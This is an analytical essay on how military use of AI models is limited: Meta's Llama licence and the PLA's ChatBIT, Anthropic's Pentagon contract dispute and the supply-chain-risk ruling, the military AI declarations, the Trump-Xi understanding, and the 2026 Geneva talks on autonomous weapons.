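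In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on Llama. That November, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that the six came from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had adapted Llama to answer questions on military subjects, and expected ChatBIT to be useful for intelligence analysis, strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

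ChatBIT's base model was old and small. Pomfret and Pang identify it as the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, while Gizmodo's *Open Source Bites Back as China’s Military Makes Full Use* calls it Llama 13B. ChatBIT reached about 90% of GPT-4's ability, according to Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes*, but the researchers ran those tests themselves, presumably on the narrow tasks they had trained it for. The paper is good evidence that military researchers ignored Meta's ban, but it doesn't show that any unit in the field has used ChatBIT.

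Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", but it could do little more. It could not have checked whether the Chinese institutes had obeyed an order to delete the model, and a lawsuit in California would probably have been futile. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, understates the difficulty when it writes that enforcing the ban "remains a challenge".

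The public found out about ChatBIT only because its makers wrote a paper about it, and even then the Reuters report came five months later. An army that wrote nothing would have left no trace. Default refusals couldn't have made up for this lack of detection, because a model can refuse to explain nerve agents to everybody but can't distinguish a staff officer's question about supply lines from a history student's.

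Meta then allowed American agencies and allied governments to use Llama for defence. Xataka On presents the change as a reaction to ChatBIT, and the order of events fits, though the prospect of defence business would also explain it. Meta's restriction now depended mainly on who was using Llama rather than on what they used it for, like the rules the American government attaches to its chips. The change didn't affect the PLA, which still had the weights and still lacked permission.

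The change also suggests that American agencies and their contractors had been following the ban, since they would have had little need for permission if they had been ignoring it as the Chinese researchers did. This fits Kyle Mitchell's view that a licence deters people who read it and could face a lawsuit. The ban probably held back the armed forces that Meta was most willing to help.

The newer open models DeepSeek V4, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer have permissive licences that don't forbid military use, so an army can use them without breaching any term. Cheung and Wang count the Chinese military among the institutions that benefit from running open models on their own machines. A search for licence breaches like ChatBIT would miss all such permitted use.

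### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic had more control than Meta because it sold a service and hadn't published its weights. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the early history of the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, and Pete Hegseth is its secretary.

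| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth orders his department to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts |
| February 24 | He meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives him until February 27 to accept it |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally determines that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk" |
| March 6 | The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
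| August | A federal court in California rules against a parallel designation |
| September 25 | The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion, 2-1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon's main argument is that a company shouldn't decide what the armed forces may do. The law already limits them, and a company's additional limits might get in the way during a war. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary on a conservative legal site, summarises the ruling as holding that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

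The government also claimed that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the majority accepted this, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November 2026. The fear is reasonable for an army, because a supplier that can change a model's behaviour or end the service could do so halfway through an operation, whether on principle, by mistake or under outside pressure. But the same ability makes hosted access the most dependable way to export a norm.

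Anthropic doesn't dispute that the Pentagon can buy from somebody else. It objects that the designation goes well beyond declining to buy, because it covers use of Claude in the department's systems by both the department and its contractors. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Anthropic also warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

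The courts have split, though on different questions. In August the Californian court found that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court in Washington reviewed a separate designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judges Katsas and Rao held, over Judge Henderson's dissent, that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk of the kind that law covers. Because the designations rest on different laws, one can be struck down without invalidating the other, but Anthropic argues that the decisions conflict and that the full court should settle the matter.

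The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast. If the full court ruled for Anthropic, the company would be free of the label, but the Pentagon still wouldn't have to accept its terms.

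It's hard to know how well the limits worked before the quarrel. Even with hosted access, a defence department would probably keep outsiders away from its secret work, in which case Anthropic would have depended partly on the customer's word, as Meta did.

This dispute was between an American company and its own government, so no norm crossed a border, but it matters for exports in two ways. First, one of Anthropic's two limits protects only Americans, so a foreign government that bought Claude on the same terms would have no promise from Anthropic about surveillance of its citizens. Second, other defence ministries can apply the Pentagon's reasoning to American suppliers. If a vendor's control over its model is a risk to the vendor's own government, it is a greater risk to a foreign army, which has less influence over the vendor and may also have to worry about the US government. The obvious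 remedy is to download an open-weight model, whose developer has no such control over it.

### Declarations on responsible military AI

Governments have also made their own statements on military AI, which don't depend on any supplier. In February 2023 the United States proposed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Under it, military use of AI must comply with international law and remain accountable, including "within a responsible human chain of command and control". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or set penalties for violations.

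Support grew quickly at first. Forty-five countries had joined by mid-November 2023, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea but not China, according to Wang in the South China Morning Post. A week later the number was 47 (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023). By March 2024 it was 54, and the State Department hosted a first meeting at which the endorsing states planned three working groups (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024).

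A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, began in the Netherlands. About 60 countries endorsed each of the first two summit documents, in 2023 and 2024. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit, at A Coruña in Spain, but only 35 signed. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* lists Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories. The United States, which had endorsed the 2024 document, did not sign, and neither did China, which had not endorsed it.

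The A Coruña document contains 20 principles. They include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and training for operators, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. States also agree to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each state decide what to withhold.

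Many countries held off from endorsing the text even though it had no legal force. Several delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made governments wary of signing anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each government would like restrictions but fears accepting them while its adversaries don't. A Chinese analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* thinks China found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance.

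According to Afina, the document lost support partly because it had become more specific, even though it was still voluntary. Her explanation gives some reason to doubt that voluntary declarations will gradually become binding rules.

In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn describe the United States as stepping back from leadership of these talks. They don't report that it has formally left the Political Declaration, but they refer to the declaration's training and support work as something "previously done" and suggest that REAIM take over some of it. The United States, which wrote the declaration, seems to have let it lapse without renouncing it. A government can abandon a declaration by sending a smaller delegation, without having to publish a new document as a supplier must when it drops a licence term.

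There is little sign that endorsing these texts changed any country's military doctrine. The clearest doctrinal document is the Pentagon's updated directive on autonomy in weapons, from early 2023. It built on earlier American policy, and the State Department proposed the Political Declaration at about the same time. The declaration therefore looks like an attempt to get other countries to adopt existing American practice. Researchers would have to compare the weapons-testing rules of endorsers and non-endorsers before and after 2023 to find out whether it succeeded, but many of those rules are secret.

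Horowitz and Kahn make the best case for continuing anyway. They argue that most armed forces want to know how to use AI safely and effectively, and that REAIM connects the diplomats who discuss restrictions with the people fielding the systems. Middle-sized powers could use it to share testing methods whether or not the United States and China take part. This is a more modest aim than limiting what armies do, but probably more achievable, because armies have their own reasons to avoid weapons that fail.

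### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Neither the United States nor China signed at A Coruña, but nine months later their presidents apparently reached an understanding of their own when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, and he called this one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

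Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. A drone that picks out and attacks a single truck by itself would break the first rule but might be allowed under the other two.

The written record doesn't show which he meant. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds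 that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The understanding may still have some value. Neither government has an obvious interest in letting software start a war, so both might keep the promise without any enforcement. It could also give officials a starting point for the AI dialogue that the two countries announced in September, when their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). But if both sides would have kept the promise anyway, it changes nothing, and without an agreed text, either can later say that it promised less.

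### Geneva: a mandate without a legal form

The only talks on lethal autonomous weapons that could lead to a binding rule took place in Geneva in the same week. These weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. After more than ten years of discussion, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to decide what to do about them. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

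Most governments wanted a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had voted on October 29 for a United Nations resolution on AI weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and wanted a draft finished in 2027.

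Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a "draft protocol" by 2028. Governments kept the two years but dropped the commitment to a protocol, which is a binding addition to the convention. Early on November 21 they told a group of experts to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. They will wait until the drafting is over to decide whether it should be binding.

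Russia and the United States were the main opponents of a treaty mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Supporters of a treaty reply that the people who drafted those laws did not have automated targeting in mind.

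Observers disagree about whether Geneva was a success. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", since the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian's observation that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years. Thöni's view is a fair judgement of what was possible in Geneva, but the record favours pessimism about what the experts will achieve, because they must also agree by consensus and both opponents will take part.

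A treaty would have a large advantage over the other measures governments and companies have tried, because a rule about weapons would apply to any model an army uses, including one it trained itself or a copy it downloaded years ago. Meta's ban applied only to Llama, and Anthropic's contract only to Claude. But a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and breaches would be difficult to prove. Inspectors could examine a drone without learning whether a person had approved its last attack, and an engineer might be able to remove the need for approval with a software update.

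### Who is bound, and who pays

| | Whom it binds | Who can see a breach | Cost of a breach | Did a military user change course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's licence | Anyone who accepts Meta's terms, in theory | Almost nobody, unless the user publishes | Loss of a licence the user may not need | Probably some American agencies, until Meta let them in, but not the PLA's researchers |
| Anthropic's contract | The customer, while the contract lasts | Perhaps Anthropic, in part | Possible loss of the service | No, the Pentagon rejected the limits and excluded the supplier |
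| Declarations and the Trump-Xi understanding | Nobody legally | The state itself, and perhaps foreign intelligence services | Embarrassment | No known case |
| A Geneva instrument | Undecided | Probably the same as for a declaration | Undecided | Too early to tell |

The last column almost certainly understates the effect of these limits. The record consists mostly of failures because quarrels make the news, whereas nobody reports it when an army reads a licence and picks another model, or when a staff officer drops a plan because of a declaration.

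Even so, the largest penalty in the record fell on a supplier. The Chinese researchers who broke Meta's rule suffered no known consequence, and the countries that stayed away from A Coruña faced no penalty. Anthropic kept to its limits and lost a customer, along with any contractor that wanted to use Claude in the Pentagon's systems. Other companies will have noticed. If they respond by accepting "any lawful use", the norm will also disappear from their contracts with foreign armies, because a company would find it hard to refuse an ally what it grants its own government.

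Military use is the least favourable case for the view that exports spread norms. A defence ministry may want the very uses that the supplier forbids and has the staff to look for a way round the restrictions, whereas a health ministry keeps a supplier's refusals because it has no reason to remove them. The case also offers little support to advocates of binding agreements, because the United States and Russia, two of the states whose conduct matters most, prevented a treaty mandate.

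The Pentagon's preferred wording, "any lawful use", makes the law the only limit on what the armed forces do with a model, so a change in the law would change every such contract at once, without suppliers having to ask. If Congress banned the mass surveillance that Anthropic was worried about, or the United States joined a Geneva protocol that prohibited attacks without human control, the contracts would no longer allow those uses. Until then, the clause gives a supplier no say over an autonomous weapon that the existing laws of war permit.
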